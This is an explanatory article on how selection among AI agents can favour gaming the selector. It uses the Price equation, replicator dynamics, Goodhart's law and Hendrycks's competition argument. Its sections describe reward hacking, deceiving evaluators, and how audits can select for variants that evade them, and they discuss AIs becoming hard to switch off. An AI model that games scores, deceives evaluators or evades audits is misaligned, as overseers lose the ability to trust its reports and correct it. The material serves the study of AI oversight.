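# Evolutionary selection of AI agents: when selection favours gaming the selector

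## What selection among AI agents is

Selection among AI agents is the process by which some agents become more common or influential than others because of how they behave. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works through a task over many steps with little supervision. Developers select when they keep only the version that does best on a test. Training algorithms select when they strengthen behaviour that earned a reward, and customers select when they leave one product for another. Most of this selection is based on a score, and an agent can often raise its score without doing what the people who designed it wanted. Much of the vocabulary for describing selection among agents comes from evolutionary biology.

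In a simple example of selection, twenty agents answer the same arithmetic questions. A program marks the answers, deletes the five agents with the lowest marks and replaces them with altered copies of the five best. It then repeats the procedure with new questions. After a few dozen rounds, the population may answer very differently from the original one because the mix of agents has changed, even though no individual agent has learned anything. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment in which twenty language-model agents traded in a market and were removed for going bankrupt rather than for low marks.

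### Variation, heredity and differential propagation

The standard account of when such a process counts as evolution by natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's argument to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population differ (variation). Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population will change.

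The twenty agents stop adapting if any one condition is missing. If they are all identical, their marks give no basis for choosing between them. If a programmer writes each replacement from scratch, the replacements don't inherit whatever made the high scorers good. If the program deletes agents by lottery, the population may still drift, but high marks no longer influence its direction.

Lewontin's principles are general enough to apply to software. They do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be inherited through genes or culture. They also do not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster. Lewontin's simplest example is a test tube in which an enzyme copies RNA molecules. When experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant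 mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present.

An agent's fitness is how many copies or how much continued use it gets in a particular environment, relative to its rivals. An agent can be very fit without being useful to anyone.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but he loosens heredity to "retention", which requires only that later versions tend to resemble earlier ones. Retention occurs when a developer trains a new model from scratch but reuses an old model's data and design, or when one agent imitates another. This is reasonable, but it extends heredity from near-perfect copying to loose resemblance, and selection has only a weak effect on traits that are passed on loosely.

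### What software agents inherit and how it changes

AI agents inherit mainly weights, code and prompts. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that determine how it responds. Code is the program around the network, which controls, for instance, what tools the agent can use. A prompt is the written instruction given to the model before it starts. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a larger model, and stored memories. In the market that Pilgrim and colleagues built, every agent ran on the same model and only the prompt differed, so the inherited material was entirely English text that anyone could read.

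The mutation operator is whatever makes the altered copies. In older work on evolving programs, it typically made random changes, such as flipping a bit or swapping an instruction. A language model can now make the changes instead. Pilgrim and colleagues asked one to rewrite a successful agent's prompt "with variation". Copies made this way usually still work, but the model's rewrites are biased towards certain changes. If it tends to make prompts longer and more careful, the population will become wordier and more careful over the generations even without selection.

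This kind of drift, caused by the mutation operator alone, is a mutation bias, and it is easy to mistake for adaptation. A neutral control run, which keeps the copying and the variation but removes agents at random, shows how much change occurs without selection. Only the difference between that run and the real one is evidence of selection.

Software agents also differ from organisms in what they can pass on. An agent that discovers a trick while working and writes it into its memory can pass it directly to its copies. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* lists this inheritance of acquired traits among the reasons AI evolution could outpace biological evolution, along with the ability to improve agents by design instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

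When two traits share a cause, selection on one also changes the other. These are called correlated traits. A language model that writes out its working tends to get more sums right and also produces more text. When Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents for the text they produced, accuracy fell too, although accuracy was not part of the payment rule.

### Being copied, being kept and being reinforced

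The twenty agents gain ground by being copied. An agent can also gain ground by staying in use while others are retired. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example of selection outside biology. Users abandoned Internet Explorer, Microsoft issued its last version in 2022, and the company moved to a new browser built on the same foundation as its rival, Chrome. A company selects among language models in the same way when it retires one and sends the traffic to another. This kind of selection doesn't require altered copies, but without new variants it soon ends, because once the best available agent is in use everywhere there is nothing left to choose between.

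Reinforcement learning changes a single model, without any agent dying or reproducing. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded actions more likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes this as competition among "cognitive patterns", meaning computations inside the model that influence what it does. A pattern is selected when it gains influence over the model's actions. In the essay's example, a circuit makes a robot reach for trash when trash is near, and training strengthens the circuit if reaching for trash earns reward.

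With copying, the variation is between agents, while with reinforcement it is between one agent's attempts. Copies inherit the original agent's prompt, code or weights, whereas a reinforced pattern persists because each update adjusts the network only slightly. All these routes act on behaviour and its results, so whatever produced the favoured behaviour spreads, whether or not it is what the developers intended.

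The routes can favour different behaviour. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) imagine an environment that rewards finishing the task in 80 percent of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20 percent. The rewarded action is the same for every copy in a generation, and copies that take the other action leave no descendants. A single agent does best by always finishing the task, which is rewarded 80 percent of the time, and reinforcement for average reward would train it to do that. But a lineage (an agent and all its descendants) that always finishes the task dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run splits its copies 80 to 20 between the two actions, even though a copy choosing at those odds is rewarded only 68 percent of the time. This exact split depends on every copy facing the same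 environment in each generation and on unrewarded copies leaving no descendants.

Reinforcement and staying in service can conflict too. Developers sometimes run tests in which they credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that pursues reward will accept, and the developers will then probably try to train the tendency out before release, so a model that pursues its own continued influence will decline. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats these as separate motivations for this reason, and adds a third, which is caring only about the return on the current action.

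### Gaming, with and without intention

The selector is whatever determines which agents get copied, kept or reinforced. It may be a person, a program, a market or an open environment. The fitness signal is the score, reward, payment or approval used to sort the agents. In the small example, the selector is the marking program and the fitness signal is the mark. The program acts for the people who wrote it, who wanted correct answers.

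Suppose the marking program has a flaw and counts any reply containing the correct number as right. In round six, a rewritten prompt happens to tell its agent to list several candidate results. That agent's mark goes up, the program copies the agent, and some rounds later most of the population replies with lists. By then the marks are the highest yet, although the answers have become less useful. This is gaming, which means raising the fitness signal without raising what the selector wanted. When it happens in training, researchers call it reward hacking.

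No agent in this story knows that the marking program exists. The trait arose by accident in a rewrite and spread because selection favoured it. Pilgrim and colleagues designed their market to show that adaptation in general doesn't require such knowledge. They never told the agents about the payment rule or the possibility of bankruptcy, and gave them no feedback or memory, yet the populations adapted to the payment rule. They don't call the result reward hacking, because no individual agent exploited a specification. That reservation is fair if gaming is something an agent sets out to do. For studying selection, though, it is more useful to treat gaming as a property of the traits that spread, whatever the agent knows.

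Intention still matters for predicting what an agent will do. Redwood Research reserves the term reward hacking for rote habits, such as hardcoding the answer to a faulty test, and distinguishes these from models that aim at reward or at deployment. Fixing the marking program would immediately remove the list-making agents' advantage, but an agent that understood the marking and wanted high marks would start looking for another flaw. *The behavioral selection model* gives a reason to expect training to move models towards wanting high scores. Across many different environments, a general motive to score well continues to bring reward where no rote trick has formed yet. However, training may contain so few kinds of reward that a handful of tricks is enough.

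Even a deliberate attempt to influence selection works only if it changes the quantity that selection depends on. The same essay considers a model that changes the reward recorded in a log file but not the reward used in training. The model gains nothing from the higher logged reward, because it doesn't affect which models are selected.

Deception is gaming that works by giving the evaluator a false picture, whether or not the agent intends it. If human graders replaced the marking program, one prompt might lead its agent to say it had double-checked a result when it had checked nothing. If graders gave such replies higher marks, the false claim would become more common. The common cuckoo, one of Hendrycks's examples, lays eggs that other birds take for their own, though it is not thought to have any idea what those birds believe.

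In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry accepts that blind evolution can produce deception of this functional sort, but sets strict conditions for concluding that it has. Deceptive agents must outcompete honest ones over many generations, and the deceptiveness must be heritable and give an advantage in the environment where selection actually happens. Boudry suspects that much of the apparent deception in current language models arises instead because they continue text in the manner of the people who wrote their training data. A deceptive answer on its own is therefore weak evidence of selection for deception.

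Economists knew of the general problem long before anyone bred prompts. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which optimizing the measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal.

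### Breeders and ecosystems

Selection among AI agents depends as much on who controls the copying as on what the score measures. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) distinguishes two settings. In the breeder setting, people set the fitness signal and control which systems reproduce. In the ecosystem setting, systems reproduce on their own and the open environment determines which persist.

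Boudry illustrates the difference with two programs that both satisfy Lewontin's conditions. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to write new versions of them, and tests these on sets of programming problems. Boudry classes it as breeding because people chose the problems and the scores largely determine which agents have offspring. Tierra is a sandboxed ecosystem in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and nobody grades them.

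Many real cases fall in between. When a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people can copy and modify it, each with their own idea of what is good. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that these people are still breeders, however many there are, and that dogs and crops came about in much the same way. Both are partly right, because a breeder is defined as someone who sets the fitness signal and controls the copying. The people who pick among open models do set the fitness signal, but nobody controls the copying.

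Gaming means something slightly different in the two settings. A breeder has a goal, which a high-scoring agent may or may not meet. Breeders usually judge agents by outward behaviour, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point out in *Reply to Boudry* that such testing can miss rare and catastrophic failures. An open environment has no goal, so a program that persists there by hiding from deletion cheats only the people trying to delete it. The HUN-REN Centre warns in its account of the work that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for escaping that control.

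Among the twenty agents, the list-making trick spread because a rewrite happened to produce it, copies inherited it, and it scored better than plain answers under a marking program that nobody had checked. If any of these had been different, the trick would not have spread. Real selectors are harder to inspect than a marking program, and real agents can do far more than list numbers. Under what conditions does gaming spread among real agents, and what stops it?

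## The mathematics of selecting on an imperfect score

Most scores reward both real quality and gaming. Selecting on such a score can raise both, or raise gaming while lowering quality. The outcome depends on how much agents differ in each, and on whether the agents that game more also do better work.

### The Price equation

In the early 1970s the population geneticist George Price found an identity that divides any change in the average value of a trait in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect copying. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the version for separate generations in a few lines.

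Suppose a population contains several types of agent. Type i makes up a share xᵢ of the population, has fitness fᵢ, and has a value zᵢ of some trait, such as the length of its answers. Let F be the average fitness and Z the average of the trait. Selection changes the share of type i from xᵢ to xᵢfᵢ/F, so a type with twice the average fitness doubles its share. Copying then alters the trait itself. If the mutation operator changes it by dᵢ on average when copying type i, the new average is

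Z′ = Σ xᵢ (fᵢ/F)(zᵢ + dᵢ).

Subtracting the old average gives

Z′ − Z = [Σ xᵢ (fᵢ/F) zᵢ − Z] + Σ xᵢ (fᵢ/F) dᵢ.

The average of fᵢ/F is 1, so the bracket is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. That is a covariance, and the result is the Price equation:

Z′ − Z = Cov(f/F, z) + Σ xᵢ (fᵢ/F) dᵢ.

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when fitter agents tend to have more of the trait. The remaining sum is the mutation term, which is the average change in the trait during copying, with each type weighted by the number of copies it leaves.

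If the trait is fitness itself and copying is exact, the equation reduces to Var(f)/F. A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness never falls. This is a form of Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Average fitness can fall when copying is imperfect enough for the mutation term to outweigh the variance.

The selection term is only a correlation. As *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) points out, a trait may raise fitness, fitness may raise the trait, or a third factor may raise both. The equation also gives the next generation's average but not its covariance, so averages alone aren't enough to predict later generations. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) improves on this by adding a second equation for the variance.

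The weighting in the mutation term affects how far a neutral control can be trusted. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives the example of very sick individuals who never reproduce, but whose offspring would differ sharply from them if they did. Because they leave no offspring, this difference adds nothing to the mutation term. A neutral control removes agents at random, so the equivalents of the sick individuals do get copied, and the control can drift in a way the real run does not. The control is a good guide to mutation bias only if the mutation operator alters strong and weak agents in much the same way.

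### A score that adds quality and gaming

Let an agent's score be s = v + g, where v is the part it earns through real quality and g the part it earns through gaming. Suppose copies are exact and the number of copies is proportional to the score, with S the average score. The Price equation then gives

change in average gaming = [Var(g) + Cov(v, g)] / S

change in average quality = [Var(v) + Cov(v, g)] / S.

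If gaming and quality are unrelated, the covariance is zero and both rise, each in proportion to its variance across agents. A developer who sees real quality improving therefore cannot conclude that gaming is under control. If no agent games the score, Var(g) is zero and selection cannot increase gaming until the mutation operator produces an agent that does.

Average quality falls when Cov(v, g) is more negative than −Var(v), which requires agents that game more to tend to do worse work. Agents must also differ more in gaming than in quality, because the size of a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. Average quality and average gaming cannot both fall, since their changes add up to Var(s)/S.

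Suppose half the agents are honest, with quality 6 and gaming 0, and half are gamers, with quality 4 and gaming 5. Their scores are 6 and 9, for an average of 7.5. After one round of copying in proportion to score, the honest share is 0.5 × 6/7.5, or 40 percent. The average score has risen from 7.5 to 7.8 even though average quality has dropped from 5 to 4.8, because average gaming has risen from 2.5 to 3.

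Mutation can hide the decline in quality. If selection lowers average quality by 0.2 in a round and a language model's rewrites of the prompts raise it by 0.3, quality rises by 0.1 overall. Separating the two effects requires either a neutral control or a direct comparison of parents with their copies.

### Traits that selection moves without rewarding

A selector that rewards only real quality may still increase gaming if the two share a cause. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, separated selection on a trait from selection on correlated traits by regressing relative fitness on all the measured traits at once. Each trait's coefficient, called its selection gradient β, is the change in relative fitness per unit increase in that trait with the other measured traits held fixed.

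To predict the next generation, breeders combine the gradients with a table of inherited variances and covariances. *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* writes out the rule, which for two traits is

change in trait 1 = C₁₁β₁ + C₁₂β₂

change in trait 2 = C₁₂β₁ + C₂₂β₂.

Here C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the inherited variances and C₁₂ is the inherited covariance. Trait 2 can change even when β₂ is zero, if C₁₂ is not zero.

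In this example, trait 1 is task skill and trait 2 is skill at exploiting the test. Both may draw on a good understanding of what the test measures, which would make them covary. Both variances are 1, the covariance is 0.6, and the selection gradients are 0.1 on task skill and 0 on exploitation. Task skill then rises by 0.1 per generation and exploitation by 0.06, although selection does not act on exploitation directly. To keep exploitation constant, the selector must penalise it with a gradient of −0.06, which reduces the gain in task skill from 0.1 to 0.064, a loss of 36%.

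The regression method works only for traits someone has measured, which is a serious weakness for studying gaming. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) contrast it with a direct estimate of the inherited covariance between a trait and fitness, which cannot distinguish direct from indirect selection. Gaming usually goes unmeasured, so a regression will assign its advantage to whatever measured trait accompanies it. For example, if agents that use a hidden trick also word their answers confidently, the regression will make confident wording look valuable.

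The prediction rule also relies on inherited values following a normal distribution, according to *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*. Agents that either have a trick or lack it don't fit that assumption, so for them it is safer to count the agents of each type directly.

### How fast gamers spread, and what an audit does

Let honest agents have fitness 1.0 and gamers 1.2, with exact copying and gamers initially making up 1 percent of the population. The ratio of gamers to honest agents starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. It reaches 1 to 1 after t generations, where 1.2ᵗ = 99, so t is about 25.

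The gamers' share rises by only about 0.2 percentage points in the first generation, because selection in a population of two types is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the gamers' share. When their share reaches half, the same advantage raises it by 4.5 points in one generation. After ten generations, a reviewer who inspects 20 random agents still has about a 30 percent chance of finding no gamers.

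Suppose an audit removes each gamer with probability q before copying. A gamer's expected fitness becomes 1.2(1 − q), which is below 1 only if q exceeds 1/6, or about 17 percent. A weaker audit only delays the takeover. An audit that catches 10 percent of gamers lowers their expected fitness to 1.08, and they reach half the population in about 60 generations instead of 25.

The threshold depends on how much gaming raises fitness. If gamers have a fitness advantage a over honest agents, the audit must catch more than a/(1 + a) of them, so if a trick doubles fitness, the audit must catch over half of the agents that use it. False alarms also raise the threshold. If the audit removes 5 percent of honest agents, it has to catch about 21 percent of gamers to cancel the original advantage.

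Suppose the audit catches 25 percent of ordinary gamers. Their fitness is now 0.9, so they decline. Then a variant arises that games the same way but evades the audit 95 percent of the time. Its fitness is 1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14, so it spreads. The table gives the share each kind of gamer would reach starting from 1 percent, with honest agents making up the rest.

| Kind of gamer | Fitness | After 10 generations | After 25 | After 50 |
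|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 1.20 | 5.9% | 49% | 99% |
| Audit catches 10% | 1.08 | 2.1% | 6.5% | 32% |
| Audit catches 25% | 0.90 | 0.4% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| Evasive variant, caught 5% of the time | 1.14 | 3.6% | 21% | 88% |

Without an audit, the evasive variant would have no advantage over ordinary gamers, since both would have fitness 1.2. The audit creates the advantage, and in that sense it selects for evasion. It can favour evasion even when staying hidden reduces a variant's fitness by 10 percent. Without an audit, such a variant would have fitness 1.08, below the ordinary gamers' 1.2, but under the audit its fitness is about 1.03 and theirs is 0.9.

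The audit is still useful because the evasive variant has to arise before it can spread, and most of its likely parents are gamers, which the audit keeps rare. How long the audit keeps working therefore depends on the mutation operator. A random change to a prompt may almost never produce evasion, whereas a language model that rewrites the prompt after reading about the audit might produce it on the first attempt.

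### Reinforcement as selection among actions

The same arithmetic applies to a single model in training, with the probabilities of its actions in place of the shares of a population. Let π(a) be the probability that the model takes action a, and r(a) the reward. A multiplicative update raises each probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

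π′(a) = π(a) exp(k r(a)) / Σ π(b) exp(k r(b)),

where k sets the size of the step. Selection among exact copies has the rule x′ᵢ = xᵢfᵢ/F. The two are identical if an action's fitness is exp(k r). So if a model takes a shortcut 1 percent of the time, and the extra reward makes the shortcut's factor 1.2 times that of honest work, the shortcut reaches 50 percent after about 25 updates.

The multiplicative rule is called Hedge in online learning and replicator dynamics in biology. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) treats this equivalence as well known. In continuous time, a share grows at a rate equal to its size times the difference between its payoff and the average payoff.

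Ordinary policy-gradient training, the family of methods behind most reinforcement learning of language models, only approximates this. It adjusts the numbers from which the model computes its probabilities. Hennes and colleagues show that each adjustment has an extra factor of π(a), so the probabilities of rare actions change slowly. With the same rewards and step size, the shortcut would need roughly 300 updates, instead of 25, to go from 1 percent to 50 percent.

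That delay also makes a model harder to correct. Hennes and colleagues simulated a coin-matching game in which the opponent played heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest. The ordinary method had nearly stopped playing tails by the time tails became the winning choice, and it was slow to switch back. A model that has settled on an exploit is in a similar position when developers fix the test, because it now rarely does honest work.

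Some training methods in current use correspond mathematically to selection. One is GRPO, which has a model answer the same question several times and rewards each answer according to how it compares with the group. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that when the rewards contain no errors, GRPO is pure selection and moves probability from below-average to above-average types of answer. With a standard penalty for straying from the previous policy, it follows replicator dynamics exactly.

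The actions of a real network share parameters, so rewarding one answer also changes the probability of others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) accounts for this by including rewards from other questions in a strategy's fitness on one question, weighted by how strongly an update for one answer affects another. These weights play much the same role as inherited covariances in breeding, because rewarding one behaviour can make another more likely even if the other earned nothing. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, GRPO and two related methods concentrate the model on fewer and fewer strategies.

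In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built an example in which the selection is easy to see. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, to imitate two characters equally often. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses questions labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. The questions differ only in their labels. They then rewarded only correct answers to A questions, and gave no reward for using either name.

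The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40 to 63 percent, close to the original model's 65 percent, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40 percent to zero. The A and B questions were the same, so the model could still answer the B questions, but training had selected the character that refused them. The pattern recurred in three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. But Barzdukas and colleagues designed the two characters to be cleanly separable, so the experiment shows that training can work by reweighting existing behaviours, but not how much of ordinary training works this way.

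They also prove that under the ordinary gradient rule, if two behaviours earn the same top reward, the one that starts out more common gains on the other. Under replicator dynamics, their ratio would stay fixed. So if a trick and honest work score equally well, ordinary training favours whichever the model did more often before training.

### Four ways for a score to come apart from its goal

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures of scores into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant had regulators and machine learning in mind more than breeding, although they mention evolution as one form of selection pressure. Most of the cases above fit their scheme, though some fit awkwardly.

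Regressional failure occurs because a score is the goal plus an error, so selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, agents that score 10 points above the mean are, on average, only 5 points above the mean in quality. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. Under repeated selection, though, the error builds up only if copies inherit it. If the extra 5 points came from a trick in the prompt, the copies keep the trick and the next round of selection adds to it. Copies do not inherit luck, so the mutation term cancels any gain that came from it.

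The harm done by selecting on an imperfect score depends on the score's largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that heavy selection is more likely to harm the goal when the gap between goal and score has a long tail, meaning that huge gaps are rare but not negligible. If one agent in a thousand finds a bug that awards a million points, those agents will top the ranking, however good the others are.

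In extremal failure, selection pushes the population into a region where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is faster than it was built to measure. An agent's answers might get better with length up to 500 words and worse after that. Selecting on a score that favours length would then improve quality for some generations and later reduce it. The covariance between score and quality would go from positive to negative, and this change couldn't be predicted from the early generations' data.

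Causal failure is harder to classify. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be both long and good. If a scoring model learns to favour length, answers will then get longer without getting better. Manheim and Garrabrant would probably not call this causal, because they reserve the word for a regulator who intervenes directly and apply the first two labels when there is only selection. The distinction corresponds to the two terms of the Price equation. A program that keeps the agents with the longest answers changes length through the selection term, while a language model that responds to the winners' length by adding an instruction to write more to every new prompt is intervening, and changes length through the mutation term.

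Adversarial failure requires an agent with its own goals that responds to the selector's choice of measure. The evasive gamers in the audit example resemble such agents, but their evasion can arise as an accident of copying. When it does, the case is not adversarial by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, even though the auditor faces much the same problem. In an adversarial case, the agent knows what the selector will measure and applies its own selection first, arranging the options so that the selector's choice serves the agent's goals. AI systems that design other AI systems would be in a good position to do this.

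### Agents that design their successors

Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, models a population in which AI systems write the next generation. Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, but the changes an AI makes when it designs a program need not be any of these. Harris therefore replaces the usual landscape of genes with an infinite tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might propose, each with a fixed probability. Evolution moves only outward along the tree, so it never returns to an earlier program.

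People decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and this amount is the program's fitness. They do not control which successors a program proposes.

Average fitness need not rise in this model. Suppose each program has exactly one possible successor, so the population moves down a single chain. If fitness along the chain is 1, then 1/2, then 1/4, and so on, average fitness falls every generation. Programs within a generation do not vary, so the selection term is zero and the mutation term accounts for the entire decline.

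A program's own fitness is also a poor guide to how its descendants will do. Suppose program A has fitness 3 and all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 1.5. After one generation, A's line is three times as large as B's. After four, B's line has grown to 3.375 while A's is still 3, and B's keeps growing. Harris measures long-run success with the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's line multiplies per generation in the limit, which is 1 for A and 1.5 for B.

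A lineage exponent can stay the same or fall from parent to descendant, but it cannot rise, because a program's line includes everything its descendants produce. When all the exponents exist, any branch whose exponent drops below that of the first program eventually shrinks to a negligible share. Selection can therefore favour a program with a mediocre score if it designs successors that score well, whether they earn their scores or cheat.

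Harris adds a condition called η-locking to guarantee that fitness reaches a high level and stays there. Every program must have at least a fixed probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and can only produce further copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper bound, the population's average fitness converges to the highest reachable value, f*, and almost all programs eventually have a fitness close to f*.

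The proof compares growth rates. As an example, take f* = 2, η = 0.1 and a fitness threshold of 1.9. The descendants of locked programs above the threshold all stay above it, and at least one of these lineages grows by a factor of more than 1.9 per generation. Programs at or below the threshold multiply by at most 1.9. Unlocked programs above it may multiply by up to 2, but they lose at least a tenth of their offspring to the locked group, which leaves a factor of at most 1.8. The locked group above the threshold therefore outgrows all the other programs and takes over the population. The same argument works for any threshold close enough to 2, so the average fitness must approach 2.

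Under the weaker condition that each program has probability η of producing a child at least as fit as itself, the long-run geometric average of fitness stays above η times f*, but the average fitness in any one generation can keep fluctuating forever.

Harris then treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one that a program gains through real capability and one that it gains by deceiving its evaluators. Programs inherit the two parts independently. With η-locking and bounded fitness, the average of each part converges to its own maximum, because selection drives total fitness to its highest reachable value, which requires both the most capability and the most deception.

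In a small example, capability contributes 1, 2 or 3 to a program's fitness, and deception contributes 0 or 0.5. The most capable deceivers have the highest fitness, 3.5, compared with 3 for equally capable honest programs and 2.5 for deceivers of middling capability. If locked copies of the best deceivers start at 1 percent of a population otherwise made up of locked copies of the best honest programs, they reach half in about 30 generations. A smaller deception bonus would slow the takeover but not prevent it. With a bonus of 0.05, reaching half would take about 280 generations.

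### Testing the assumptions

The independence assumption rules out a trade-off between capability and deception. In the small case, suppose deceptive programs never design a successor with capability above 2. The combination worth 3.5 then never arises. The best deceptive program has fitness 2.5 and the best honest one has 3, so selection favours the honest program. Harris's convergence result still holds because it concerns total fitness, but capability and deception no longer both reach their maximum.

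More generally, let each unit of deception add 1 to fitness and take away k units of capability, with the amount of deception, d, limited to 0.5. Total fitness for the most capable programs is then 3 − kd + d. If k is 0.4, selection still favours full deception, and total fitness reaches 3.3 while capability falls from 3 to 2.8. If k is 1.5, any deception lowers total fitness and selection removes it. If capability falls faster as deception increases, the population can settle at an intermediate level of deception. For example, with capability equal to 3 − d² and d free to go up to 1, total fitness peaks at 3.25 when d = 0.5, where capability is 2.75.

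A loss of capability prevents deception only if it exceeds the gain from deceiving. A smaller loss makes matters worse, because it lowers real quality without stopping the deception. The loss must also lower the score. If deception ruins work that nobody checks, it harms users but doesn't reduce the program's fitness, so selection proceeds as though k were zero.

If capability and deception were multiplied instead of added, the most capable and most deceptive program would still have the highest fitness, as long as deception raised fitness at every level of capability. A ceiling on the score matters more, because it removes the selection pressure for both deception and quality among the best programs. Suppose a test awards at most 3 points. The most capable honest program already scores 3, so deception gains it nothing. But a program with 2.5 points of capability and 0.5 of deception also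 scores 3, so selection does not favour the better program.

The convergence result requires fitness to be bounded. Harris constructs a case without a bound in which each new program is so much fitter than all earlier ones that its children make up nearly the whole next generation, even though most of them have fitness zero. When η is 0.1, these zero-fitness children can repeatedly make up close to 90 percent of the population while average fitness grows without limit.

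Even when fitness is bounded, convergence does not guarantee that programs become useful. Harris shows that if expected usefulness is a bounded, continuous function of fitness, it converges to the typical usefulness of programs at the top of the fitness range. That value will be low if the highest scores come mainly from tricks. And if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, the danger remains even as such programs make up a shrinking share of the population. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests rather than human judgment, which would remove the reward for deceiving people but not the reward for gaming the tests.

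Locking is a strong requirement too. A developer that archives old versions and keeps running the best of them comes close to meeting it, but the theorem also assumes that a program's fitness never changes. If evaluators replace the test every few generations, a locked copy that depends on a flaw in the old test loses its advantage. The theorems describe the limit of infinitely many generations and do not predict how fast selection acts. A training run can make thousands of updates, enough for even a small advantage to matter, but at four model releases a year, the 25 generations of the audit example would take about six years.

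Harris also acknowledges leaving out interaction between programs. The programs do not communicate, form coalitions or adapt their designs to what others are doing, and evaluators do not grow more suspicious as deception becomes common. Adding any of these could change the outcome. For example, let honest agents have fitness 1 and gamers make up a share p of the population. If evaluators become warier as gaming spreads, so that gamers' fitness is 1.2 − 0.4p, gaming stops spreading at half the population, where the two fitnesses are equal. If gamers instead cover for one another, so that their fitness is 0.9 + 0.4p, they die out when they start below a quarter of the population and take over when they start above it.

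## The argument from biological evolution and its critics

The equations show how fast a trait spreads once it raises fitness, but not whether deception or any other harmful trait will raise fitness among real AI agents. Hendrycks concludes from biology that the most influential AI agents of the future will probably be selfish, and that many will succeed by deceiving people. Critics accept most of the biology but think AI agents are more like domestic animals than wild ones.

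### Competition as the selector

In a set of lecture slides, Hendrycks summarises the argument: advanced AIs will be selfish because natural selection will be the main factor in which AIs become influential, and it favours selfish agents.

The argument starts from Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. AI agents will vary because people want different things from them. A company wants profit, an army wants an advantage over its enemies, and a private user wants an assistant that suits their habits. Later versions will resemble earlier ones, and some versions will spread further than others. These are observations about the software industry, and the critics discussed here accept them.

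Hendrycks then argues that competition will drive most of the selection among AIs. Suppose a company's AI has written good advertisements for a year from detailed instructions. The company finds that brief instructions are enough, and it checks the results less often because checking costs money and rarely finds a mistake. Later it gives the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire. A rival that keeps people in charge of these decisions is slower and more expensive, so it loses customers. Armies face similar pressure from other armies. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it, but together they leave safety measures with little influence over which AIs spread.

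Some traits that help an agent spread in these conditions, such as accuracy and low cost, are welcome. But an agent can also spread by appearing useful without being so. People who try to reward an AI for being right actually reward it for saying what they believe is right, so when they are mistaken, a false answer earns more reward than a true one. Hendrycks also expects selection to favour agents that are hard to switch off, perhaps because a business relies on them every day, and agents that gain money and influence, because these can do more for their owners.

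Hendrycks also argues that agents with looser rules will generally do better. An agent whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and more. But the extra options help only if the agent uses them well. If breaking a contract gains $10,000 but carries a 20 percent chance of a $60,000 penalty, breaking it loses $2,000 on average, and an agent that underestimates the chance of detection may break it anyway. Some customers may also pay more for an agent they know won't cheat.

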